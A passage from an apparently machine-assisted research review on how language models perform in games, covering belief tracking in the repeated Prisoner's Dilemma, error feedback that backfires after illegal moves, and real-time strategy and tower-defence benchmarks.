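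Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that this is typical. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace.

However, a belief that swings widely will sometimes be right by chance. Suppose a model's top answer is chosen at random from the five strategies. After 13 independent questions, there is a 1 − 0.8¹³ = 94.5% chance that tit-for-tat has been the top answer at least once. Answers after neighbouring sentences aren't independent, but a trace with 75 sentences still gives the model many chances to be briefly right.

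Tit-for-tat also seems to be one of the model's default guesses. Before any reasoning, the model chose it in 49.3% of tit-for-tat rounds, while it almost never identified always-cooperate or random. Some of the correct beliefs it later "lost" may therefore have been guesses it made before considering the evidence. Overall, the share of correct answers rose slightly over the trace, to 51.4%, so the model gained the right answer at least as often as it lost it.

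A useful check would be to count how often the model temporarily favoured a wrong opponent in rounds that it ended correctly. If that share is also above 90%, the 94.6% mostly reflects unstable beliefs. It would also help to count a belief only if it lasts for, say, ten sentences, as the one in the round 10 example does.

The 94.6% also comes from looking back from failed traces, so it doesn't measure how often a model that has the right answer later loses it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured this on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. They checked its answer every 512 tokens and took the first point where it was correct, regardless of how the trace ended. From each of 379 such points, they had the model finish its reasoning four more times.

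Continuing reduced accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and from 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Most of the losses came from a few problems. In a matched set of 240 traces, the researchers found five lost answers when they checked every 512 tokens and seven when they checked every 256.

Losses are probably much more common against tit-for-tat, because the model ended nearly half of those rounds with the wrong opponent as its top answer. Researchers could measure them properly with the same method. They would take the first sentence at which tit-for-tat becomes the top answer, have the model rewrite the rest of the trace several times, and count how often it ends up wrong.

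Zhou and colleagues also show that an answer taken partway through a model's reasoning can mislead. They inserted into the reasoning a sentence that called the correct answer wrong and gave a different one. The model was correct 32.2% of the time when stopped right after that sentence, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue. A sudden drop in the probability of tit-for-tat may therefore be a poor predictor of the model's final conclusion.

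Reading the traces helps separate real retractions from other failures. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a competition maths problem from correct to wrong. The model explicitly abandoned the correct answer in 54 of them, and the other 26 had different causes.

### Is the commitment premature?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the failures against tit-for-tat as premature commitment, meaning that the model settles on a wrong belief too early and doesn't reconsider it. Within a single trace, this description seems wrong for most of these rounds, because the model's belief about tit-for-tat typically settled 88% of the way through. If the model held the right belief for a while and dropped it near the end, it either committed too late or reconsidered when it shouldn't have.

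*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), which studies how models answer questions about images, uses a stricter definition. A model commits prematurely if its final answer is wrong and has been its top choice since at least the midpoint of its reasoning. Premature commitment accounted for 33.8% of one model's reasoning errors. Applying the same definition to tit-for-tat rounds would show how many involved premature commitment.

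The term fits better across rounds, because the model expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not its belief was right, and became worse at recognising tit-for-tat. The average probability it assigned to the right answer fell from 0.56 in rounds 1 to 10 to 0.43 in rounds 21 to 30, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

The last ten rounds may not contain enough information to identify the opponent, so some of this decline isn't a reasoning error. If both players defected in all ten, the opponent could be tit-for-tat, grim or always-defect. A player that initially considered all five strategies equally likely should now give each of these three about a one-third chance. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation are also ambiguous, because always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim all produce them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that some opponents are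 indistinguishable, but they don't compare the model's beliefs with what an ideal player could infer from the same ten rounds.

Uncertainty about the opponent wouldn't justify defecting forever, even for an ideal player, because the player could test the opponent. Suppose that after ten rounds of mutual defection, the player cooperates once, then defects in the next round and watches the opponent's move in that second round. Always-defect and grim will defect, and the player will have lost one point by testing. Tit-for-tat will cooperate, and the player can then return to steady cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, the player's expected total is 0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7² × 7, or about 6.9, compared with 3.3 for defecting throughout. The test is worth making whenever the chance of tit-for-tat is above roughly 22%.

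A model that keeps defecting in this position may have identified its opponent as well as the evidence allows. Its mistake is failing to gather more information, and its own defections keep the evidence ambiguous.

### Words that the model didn't write

In round 17 of another tit-for-tat game, the Jacobian lens ranked "exploit" among the model's top words 605 tokens before the word appeared in the text. The model at first considered tit-for-tat, but it soon became preoccupied with the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and it defected.

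In 73.9% of rounds across the 250 games, words about exploitation appeared in the lens but not in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about punishment in 70.6% of rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model uses concepts that it doesn't state.

The lens gives good evidence that the written trace is incomplete, but weaker evidence about what the missing parts do. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a lens reading isn't evidence that the model uses the information to reach its answer. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't test whether removing the exploitation or punishment concepts changes the model's move, though they propose this as a next step.

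Single words are also ambiguous. "Exploit" appeared often against always-cooperate, where the model may have been considering how to exploit its opponent rather than worrying about being exploited. Punishment words were most common against the random strategy, which doesn't respond to the model. Even against always-cooperate, they appeared in more than half of the segments of a typical trace. The test was lenient, since the researchers recorded the top 20 words at every token and counted a segment if any of them matched.

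*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the three layers shown for round 17, the eighth of 48, is below that range at 17%, although the useful range may differ between models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lens mainly reflects words the model may write soon. If so, when the lens shows "exploit" 605 tokens before the word appears, it probably reflects what the model was considering at that moment, not a plan to use the word later.

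### Other models and changing opponents

All these results come from one mid-sized model playing against fixed strategies. The size of the history window may also affect some models more than others. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its history window covered two past rounds, but 23.4% of the time when it covered ten. The other six models cooperated more than 95% of the time in both conditions.

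In a follow-up by the same three researchers, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B played each other instead of fixed opponents, and the software reversed each chosen move 10% of the time. After mutual defection, players with no hidden motive returned to cooperation with a probability of only 0.09, or 0.22 if they could exchange messages. Players can therefore get stuck in mutual defection with a different model and without fixed opponents, and being able to state their intentions helps them return to cooperation.

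Experiments with fixed opponents also can't measure how quickly a model notices a change of strategy. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The best model they tested took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, compared with 5.4 for people.

This comparison is shaky. Only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction says that models adapt more slowly than people, which contradicts its results. The measure is also hard to interpret, because even against opponents that never switched, the model took 2.1 rounds to "recover" and people took 3.2. Subtracting these baselines leaves delays of 1.6 rounds for the model and 2.2 for people, which are much closer than the original figures.

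Other evidence suggests that models adapt less than people do. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, people adjusted their play to two computer opponents with different rules and beat both. The models hardly adjusted, beating one and losing to the other. Sobotka and colleagues found that in repeated two-action games, models updated their internal beliefs by about the right amount in response to early evidence, but too little in response to later evidence. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the mathematically correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

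Their opponents didn't change strategy, but a model that underreacts to new evidence would probably be slow to notice if one did. Researchers could test this by changing the opponent's strategy mid-game and asking the belief question after every sentence in the rounds that follow. The answers would show whether a model that keeps playing as before has noticed the change.

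## Failed moves in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello: when feedback does not help

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model has to infer whether it is playing badly. Other games give clearer feedback. When a model makes an illegal move, the harness usually adds the move and an error message to the transcript, which the model reads before each turn, and prompts it for another move. *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, an October 2026 study by Esmail Gumaan, tests whether this makes the model less likely to write the same move. In eight very small models, the move often became more likely, mainly when the model wouldn't have made it on its own.

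### Two ways for a move to fail

In Sokoban, the player pushes a box around a small room onto a target and can't pull it. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row. In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

An illegal move breaks the rules, for example by using a full column or walking into a wall. The harness rejects it, and the position stays the same. A losing move is legal but lets the opponent win on the next turn in Connect Four, or makes the puzzle unsolvable in Sokoban, for example by pushing the box into a corner. After a losing move, the harness restores the previous position and prompts the model for another move. Software identifies losing moves exactly, by trying every reply in Connect Four and searching all possible positions in Sokoban. The study doesn't label losing moves in Othello.

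Gumaan made most of the failed moves by altering a correct one, for instance by moving it to the next column, and drew the rest at random. Every model was therefore given failed moves from the same set, including many it would never have produced itself.

### Corrective gain

The main measure, corrective gain, is the fall in the failed move's log-probability after the harness records the failure:

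G = log P(move before the attempt) − log P(move after the failure record)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Feedback that backfires has a negative gain.

The record could affect the model in two ways, because it contains both the move and the news that the move failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with "Move received.", which doesn't reveal whether the move worked. This gives two effects that add up to −G:

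- Copy effect = log P(move after the neutral message) − log P(move before the attempt)
- Message effect = log P(move after the error message) − log P(move after the neutral message)

Suppose column 4 is full, and a model has a 2% chance of choosing it. After the model tries column 4, the chance of choosing it again is 10% with the neutral message and 8% with the error message. The copy effect is log(10/2), or 1.61, and the message effect is log(8/10), or −0.22. They add up to 1.39, so the corrective gain is −1.39. The error message helped a little, but the model is still four times as likely to choose column 4 as it was before it tried that move.

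### Which models repeated their failures

The average gain across the eight models was −1.38 nats per token of the move, close to the example. The copy effect accounted for 1.34 of this, and the message effect was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. On average, the models responded to the presence of the move and hardly at all to the message that it had failed.

| Model | Corrective gain (nats per token) | 95% interval |
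|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.64 | −1.93 to −1.35 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −1.09 | −1.36 to −0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.44 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −5.45 | −6.08 to −4.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.26 to 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.87 | −1.85 to 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.64 | −1.02 to −0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.06 | −2.32 to 0.22 |

The feedback clearly backfired in four of the eight models and worked as intended in Llama-3.2-1B. Without Qwen3-0.6B, the average gain would be about −0.70, which corresponds to doubling a token's probability instead of quadrupling it.

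Feedback on illegal moves had a gain of −1.61. Feedback on losing moves had a gain of −0.39, with an interval that includes zero. But the study has only 23 positions with losing moves, and in Connect Four alone the feedback on losing moves backfired, with a gain of −0.84.

The difference may also have little to do with the rules, because the models were more likely to make the losing moves to begin with. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most likely token, they would have made 26% of the losing moves before any feedback, but only about 8% of the illegal ones. In a regression that controls for this initial probability, the effect is no smaller for losing moves than for illegal ones.

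### Why the initial probability matters

Gumaan hadn't planned to study a move's initial probability, but it explains most of the pattern. Before the attempt, a model may give one failing move a much higher probability than another. Once the transcript records the failure, the difference almost disappears. If one single-token move starts out ten times as likely as another, it ends up only about 1.5 times as likely. Writing a move into the transcript seems to pull its probability towards a common level, whatever its initial value.

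After the failure record, greedy decoding produced unlikely moves more often and likely moves less often. It never produced moves with an initial probability below 1% before the attempt, but it produced 22% of them afterwards. Among moves with an initial probability above 30%, the share it produced fell from 91% to 38%.

Almost any change to a prompt would somewhat weaken the link between the earlier and later probabilities. Gumaan therefore compared the ordinary record with a description of the failure that leaves out the move, such as "the chosen column was already full". After the description, a move that started out ten times as likely as another was still five to six times as likely. This is good evidence that including the move in the record causes most of the levelling.

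In a real game, a model's failures are moves that it was likely to make, but only 10% of the fixed test moves had an initial probability above 30%, and 48% were below 1%. The main result of −1.38 therefore mostly reflects mistakes that the models would seldom have made. Feedback did help when Gumaan used failing moves that ranked among each model's own top three choices. The gain was then 1.34, and greedy repetition fell from 66%, though it was still 32%.

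### Four attempts at a remedy

Gumaan tested several ways to stop the repetition, first on the fixed moves with three models, then in full games with two. In the full games, the models used greedy decoding and played Connect Four and Othello against a random opponent. The table compares each remedy with the ordinary record. The last column shows the share of failed moves that exactly repeated an earlier failed move.

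| What the harness does after a failure | Change in the failed move's log-probability | Exact repeats in full games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Records the move and error message | 0 | 72 |
| Also includes an instruction not to repeat failed moves | +0.03 | 71 |
| Describes the failure without the move | −0.83 | 75 |
| Deletes the attempt and asks again (clean retry) | – | 94 |
| Records the move but bans it at the decoder | – | 3 |

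The instruction made no measurable difference. It also did little to reduce repetition in an earlier study of tool calls, *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), although the one model tested solved 14 of 24 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it. Something other than reduced repetition must explain most of that improvement.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models each failed attempt as raising the error rate of the next one. Research like this motivates a clean retry, which deletes the failed attempt to remove its influence. But with greedy decoding, a model that sees the same prompt will almost certainly repeat the failed move. Random sampling would give it some chance of choosing a different one.

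Describing the failure without naming the move removed 76% of the backfiring on the fixed moves, averaged over all eight models. It didn't reduce repetition in full games, probably because it leaves the model's original preference mostly intact. That helps when the model was unlikely to choose the move anyway, but not when the move was its first choice.

A ban stops the decoder, the software that picks each token using the model's probabilities, from completing a move that has already failed. The ban nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another. Qwen2.5-0.5B was a partial exception in Connect Four. With both the ban and the description, it won seven of eight games and 5% of its moves were illegal, compared with five wins and 32% under the ordinary record. Eight games are too few to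 show that the combination works.

A trace from the tool-calling study shows how a ban can hide a problem. Qwen2.5-0.5B tried to save a number to a file, but it wrote the call in a form the harness couldn't read. Under the ordinary record, it wrote the same call five times. With the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to the end as an extra argument, so it no longer repeated itself exactly but still didn't save the file.

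Some common practices made repetition worse. Quoting the failed move in the error message made that move about twice as likely as it was under the ordinary record, and including the same failure twice in the transcript made it more than five times as likely. The harness in *LLM CHESS* quotes the rejected move in its error message, so it may contribute to the repetition it records, at least in small models.

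### What a repeated move says about revision

These results suggest that the same model in the same position may repeat a failed move or drop it depending on how the harness records the failure. A log in which a model tries the same full column five times therefore may not show that it can't revise its strategy. The wider prompt format matters too. In Sokoban, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gain of −0.33 in its usual chat format, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the format of RAGEN, a system for training models on games, its gain for illegal moves was −2.08, though the two tests used somewhat different positions.

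A low repetition rate can be just as misleading. In Othello, Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated an earlier failed move only 1% of the time under the ordinary record, but every move it made was illegal.

A measure of revision should therefore include the model's chance of making the same move without the feedback. AdvGameBench's correction success rate also lacks this baseline. Researchers should also check whether the replacement move is better. If a model's probabilities aren't available, they could estimate the baseline by asking the model for a move many times from the same position, with and without the failure record.

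### Larger models

The eight models are tiny by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so Gumaan's results don't establish that feedback also hurts frontier models. The effect may be weaker there, since feedback hurt the larger models less in the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 families, although Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

Training also affects how a model responds to feedback. Gumaan tested five versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Feedback already backfired in the version that had only learned to predict text, with a gain of −0.52. The effect mostly disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Frontier models get far more training of this kind.

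The test also measured the chance of writing the move before any reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models, including large ones that answer directly, make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

The closest test on larger models concerns failed tool calls. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary error and to stop after a permanent one. In the first experiment, five of the six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time after a temporary error and always stopped after a permanent one. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call 98% of the time after a temporary error and stopped only 2% of the time after a permanent one. Most of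 these models tended either to stop or to repeat the call, and the type of error had limited influence on which they did.

The format of the record still mattered at 70 billion parameters. With the ordinary record, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with a note at the end of the user's original request, describing the failure and advising the model to stop, it stopped only 2% of the time. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

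Some proprietary models also repeat failed calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions by searching databases and documents. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with the same arguments in 45.5% of tasks, and GPT-5-mini in 39.5%. These rates fell to 5.9% and 6.3% when the models planned the whole task first and revised the plan only after an error. GPT-4.1-mini rarely repeated itself either way. Otani and colleagues counted the repeats but didn't test whether the written record caused them.

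Failed attempts can influence a model even when it doesn't copy them exactly. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed models an incorrect solution before they solved a problem. On ten competition maths problems, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 88.8% to 88.1% for GPT-5. Several open models did worse even when the prompt labelled the solution as wrong. In a number puzzle, their answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were.

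Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also repeated wrong answers from earlier in a conversation. Nobody had told the models that the answers were wrong, so the experiment shows copying but does not test the effect of feedback.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models in a game where they follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks but recovered in 62% of those cases. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best recovery rate, at 12%. Frontier models can clearly get stuck, but a loop here may only mean that the model can't find a better link. Unlike an illegal move, returning to an earlier article doesn't trigger an error message.

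## Real-time strategy and tower defence: spending money and time during play

In Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, the position stays the same while a player decides on a move, so a model can think for ten minutes without penalty. In a real-time strategy game, both sides act continuously, and play may continue while a model is still writing. Players also earn money during the match, instead of receiving a fixed purchase budget as in AdvGameBench, and what they buy early affects how much they earn later.

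### Income, armies and scouting

In Red Alert, a war game from the 1990s, players use vehicles to harvest ore, refine it into cash, and spend the cash on soldiers, tanks and more refineries. They have to choose between building an army now and building up income to buy a larger one later.

Suppose, using invented prices, that two players each have 1,000 credits and earn 500 a minute, and that a tank costs 500. The first player buys two tanks at once. The second buys a refinery for 1,000 credits, which adds 250 credits a minute. From then on, both spend everything on tanks. After *t* minutes, the first player has 2 + *t* tanks and the second has 1.5*t*. The second player is behind by three tanks to four at two minutes, level at six each at four minutes, and ahead by twelve to ten at eight minutes.

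The refinery is therefore a good purchase only if no serious attack comes in the first four minutes. A player can scout to find out whether one is coming, but a scout costs money too, and a tank sent across the map isn't defending the base. Thinking time also matters, because if the investor takes a minute to decide on the refinery, the investor's army catches up after five minutes instead of four.

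Models make different spending choices in these games. In *LLM Skirmish*, a tournament in which models write code to play the matches, Gemini 3 Pro won 71% of its first-round matches, the highest share of any model, by swarming the enemy base with cheap fighters. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall rating, but its heavy early focus on the economy left it vulnerable to GPT 5.2. The models finished writing their code before each match began, so their response speed did not affect the results.

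### The Red Alert benchmark

*From Winning to Understanding* (2026) tests six models as commanders in 30-minute Red Alert matches. At fairly long intervals, each model issues a limited number of high-level orders about its overall plan or tactics, and a program carries them out by fixed rules. A model might order an economic expansion, for instance, and leave the construction details to the program.

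This makes the comparison fairer, since no model loses because it is bad at steering tanks. But the cap on orders is another resource limit, as an order used for scouting can't be used for the economy. The fixed rules also affect every result. If the program builds slowly or sends tanks by a bad route, the model will do worse even if its orders were sensible.

The benchmark has three tests. The first changes what the researchers call the "rules" to see whether a model still plays well. These seem to be mainly the rules the computer opponent follows, because the study's summary describes this test as play against opponents with distinct styles. A model that always invests early might beat a cautious opponent but lose to one that attacks in the second minute, and a single win rate over both would not show the difference.

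In the second test, the models play each other and receive Elo-style ratings. The third measures how well a model follows human instructions during a match, such as to surround the enemy or keep fragile units at the back. Every model gets the same instructions.

No model was best at everything. The researchers report that a model could manage its economy well but coordinate its attacks poorly, or follow instructions precisely but struggle against opponents that adapt. This is a good reason not to combine the three tests into one score.

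Besides results, the benchmark logs economic growth and spending, the ratio of combat losses, and how much of the map is visible to the model. The economic log can show whether a model never earned enough or earned plenty and didn't spend it. The other two measures are easier to misread, because a model that avoids every battle may have few losses and still lose the match, and a model may see an approaching army without preparing for it.

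Visibility can also depend on the prompt. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a turn-based war game with hidden areas, the researchers wanted a prompt that contained only rules, but the one used in their 54 recorded matches included the advice "Scout with a drone early". A model that scouts after reading this may only be following that advice.

Four of the Red Alert researchers also worked on a follow-up, *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which divides command of a Red Alert army among three copies of GLM-5.1, one each for strategy, logistics and tactics. The game carries on while they think, and each copy's last orders stay in force until it issues new ones. After every match, a fourth copy reviews the record and updates a set of short advice cards for the strategist.

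The system won three of ten matches against a balanced computer opponent without the cards, and all ten with 16 cards drawn from 80 earlier matches. A gap that large would rarely arise by luck (p ≈ 0.003). The model and interface were the same in both conditions, so neither slow responses nor missing options had made the matches without cards unwinnable, and better strategic advice was enough to win them. However, all the matches used one map and one random seed, so the cards may partly be a guide to that map.

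Tian and colleagues then had the system play ten matches against an opponent that attacks early and ten against one that defends and builds up. Against the early attacker, it had long periods with idle factories and too little cash in seven of the ten matches. Against the defensive opponent, it left cash unspent in the middle or late game in seven of ten. The same model, starting with the same cards, can therefore look short of money or wasteful depending on its opponent.

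### TowerMind: valid actions and useful ones

Tower defence removes some of this uncertainty, because the enemies follow fixed roads in planned waves. In *TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the player spends gold on towers, tower upgrades and a stronger hero. More gold appears at random places on the map, and the player must send the hero or a knight to collect it. The base starts with 20 health and loses one point for each enemy that reaches it.

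Wang and colleagues tested seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, on five levels of increasing difficulty. Each model played every level with five random seeds, once with only a text description of the game and once with a screenshot as well. The score depends on how much health the base has left. The valid action rate is the share of a model's actions that the game could carry out. Both are scaled so that 1 matches the average of five human experts.

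| Model | Score, text only | Score, with screenshot | Valid actions, text only | Valid actions, with screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
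| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The best models were much closer to the experts in valid actions than in score. They mostly chose actions the game allowed but were worse at choosing ones that helped. On the hardest level, no model scored above 0.16.

Score and valid action rate can move in opposite directions. With a screenshot, the four strongest models scored higher but made more invalid actions. With text alone, Qwen 2.5-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 90B had the same score, although Qwen's valid action rate was more than twice as high. An invalid action does little harm if the model soon makes a useful one, and a valid action may achieve nothing.

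Wang and colleagues treat invalid actions as hallucinations, meaning output that conflicts with the facts. That description fits an attempt to build a tower where there is no site for one. An attempt to build without enough gold is also invalid, but it could come from an arithmetic mistake or a failure to check the balance. Counting these two kinds of invalid action separately would show whether a model is misreading the map or mismanaging its gold.

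In the first two levels, the researchers included building sites too far from the roads for a tower to hit anything. The models consistently built on these sites, although the prompt contained the coordinates needed to rule them out. This is good evidence of poor planning, because a tower built there is wasted whatever an opponent does next.

The models also often left towers without upgrades when they had enough gold. This is weaker evidence, partly because the model's description of the game leaves out any towers under a drifting patch of fog, so a model with plenty of gold may not be able to see the tower it should upgrade. Slow responses are a less likely explanation, because the game presumably waits for each action. TowerMind accepts 187 actions per minute of game time, far more than a large model could usually produce in a real minute.

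### STAR: the same war game with and without a clock

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, measured the disadvantage of taking time to think more directly. Their benchmark, STAR, is a two-player war game on a 15-by-15 grid of hexagons. Terrain affects movement and defence, and enemy positions are hidden. Both sides start with identical units and resources. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

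Models have no time limit for thinking in the turn-based mode, while in the real-time mode the game continues as they think. Fourteen models played the turn-based mode and 18 played the real-time mode. The table shows the nine that played both.

| Model | Turn-based win rate (%) | Real-time win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100.0 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81.2 | 62.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
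| Qwen3-32B | 53.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23.1 | 72.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14.3 | 33.7 |

The opponents differed between modes, so the models' rankings matter more than their percentages. The rankings of these nine models in the two modes are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07, and Kimi-K2-Thinking went from first in one mode to eighth in the other.

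The two Qwen3-30B models make the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and differ mainly in whether they reason at length before acting. The Thinking version did better without a clock, but the Instruct version did much better in real time, where it took an average of 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for the Thinking version. About 31% of the Instruct version's tool calls failed, compared with 19% for the Thinking version. Even if the totals include failed calls, the Instruct version completed about 340 actions per game and the Thinking version about 77.

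Speed wasn't enough to win, though. Kimi-K2-Instruct won only about a third of its real-time games, and GLM-4.6 had the best record with 178 actions per game. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's success partly to the highly optimised servers that ran it. Response delay therefore depends on both the model and its servers, so the real-time ranking could change if a company bought faster hardware.

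The turn-based results may also come from few games. Several of the win rates are exact thirteenths, such as 7/13 for Qwen3-32B, as they would be if each model played one match against each of the other 13. If Kimi-K2-Thinking's perfect record is 13 wins out of 13, the 95% Wilson interval for its true win rate is about 77% to 100%, still far above its real-time result.

Screenshots had a different effect here than in TowerMind. A version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct that also processes images took only 200 actions per game, because the images slowed it down. In Li and colleagues' own figures, the models with vision made more tool-call errors in three of the four pairs compared, although they write that these models made fewer. The share of errors involving map positions fell in every pair.

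### A rating for winning well

STAR also tries to measure how efficiently a model wins. An ordinary Elo rating changes after each game as follows:

R′ = R + K (S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R) / 400))

R is the model's rating and R_opp is the opponent's. S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the result that the ratings predict, and K is 32. STAR's performance-weighted rating multiplies the change by M:

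M = 1 + αU + βT

U is the share of the winner's units that survive, and T is the share of the permitted time left over. α and β set how much U and T count. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two models with equal ratings play each other. The winner would normally gain 16 points. If it keeps 60% of its units and has 60% of the time left, M is 1.6 and it gains 25.6 points.

The top models' weighted ratings are higher than their ordinary ratings, while the weakest models' weighted ratings are lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the top models win decisively and that the weak ones win only inefficiently. But M can't fall below 1, and the weighted ratings average exactly 1,000, which suggests that the loser's penalty grows along with the winner's gain. A formula like that pushes every rating further from 1,000, even if all models win equally efficiently.

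The published figures look much like this. For 11 of the 14 turn-based models, the weighted rating is 1.3 to 1.6 times as far from 1,000 as the ordinary rating, and the other three are close to 1,000 on both ratings. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the strongest model, has a ratio near the bottom of that range. The average unit survival and game length in each model's wins would be better evidence of efficiency.

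### Why money goes unspent

A model may have a large bank balance because it planned badly, responded too slowly, or lacked a way to see or order what it needed. It may also have been saving on purpose. A log of the balance isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

Slow responses leave money idle even if the model's plan is perfect. Suppose the earlier player, who earns 500 credits a minute, takes 30 seconds to respond and orders only what it could afford when it last read the game state. It reads a balance of 250 and orders 250 credits' worth. By the time the order arrives, the balance is 500, so 250 is left over. Its balance will never fall below 250, although it always tries to spend everything, and a faster model with the same plan would leave less unspent.

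Deliberate saving probably explains some of the idle cash in *STRATA*. The advice on one card is to keep at least 500 credits after ordering infantry. Another card, revised after the matches against the defensive opponent, includes advice to stop vehicle production when cash falls to about 800. A system that follows such advice will leave money unspent on purpose, which is a mistake only if the reserve is too large.

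The simplest control for slow responses is to pause the game while the model thinks. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) did this in Beyond All Reason, a free real-time strategy game. In full matches, each model gave orders once per minute of game time. People played through the same interface, with the same information, and won all their one-on-one matches at three levels of difficulty. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won 100%, 43% and 30% of its matches at those levels. Since the game was paused and people could win with the same commands, neither slow responses nor missing commands can fully explain the gap.

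Kim and colleagues also tested the same model with different harnesses. At the easiest level, Gemini 3.7 Flash won 17% of its one-on-one matches when it used one older harness and 100% when it used theirs. Much of what looks like a model's strategic ability can therefore come from the software around it.

The harness affected spending too. At the middle level, with the full harness, Gemini gathered 39% of the two players' combined resources and accounted for 44% of their spending. Its main economic problem was probably low income, since it doesn't seem to have left unusually large sums unspent. When the researchers removed its ability to command units in groups, its share of spending fell to 38% and its win rate fell from 43% to 7%. Weaker military control may have reduced its spending because a player that loses battles also loses the buildings and workers that support its economy.

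Heavy spending does not guarantee a win. Against the easiest computer opponent, Grok 4.6 gathered and spent at least as large a share of resources as Gemini and had at least as strong an army, but it won 73% of its matches while Gemini won all of its own. Grok's units were less advanced on average, and it destroyed fewer enemies.

None of these controls shows whether a model noticed its balance. *CivBench* (2026), which tests models in the turn-based game Civilization VI, finds that they consistently fail to monitor the state of the game, even though they have tools to do so. A model may therefore leave money unspent because it has not noticed it, rather than as part of a plan. Logging when the model last checked its balance would help distinguish these two cases.

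The steering test in *From Winning to Understanding* could also help if it included economic instructions. Both examples in the study's summary concern where to place units. Suppose a model with 3,000 idle credits is told to spend everything above 500 on tanks. If it does so promptly, it was evidently able to see the money and spend it quickly enough, so its earlier saving was a choice or an oversight. If the balance stays high, the cause might be the interface, the delay or a failure to follow instructions.

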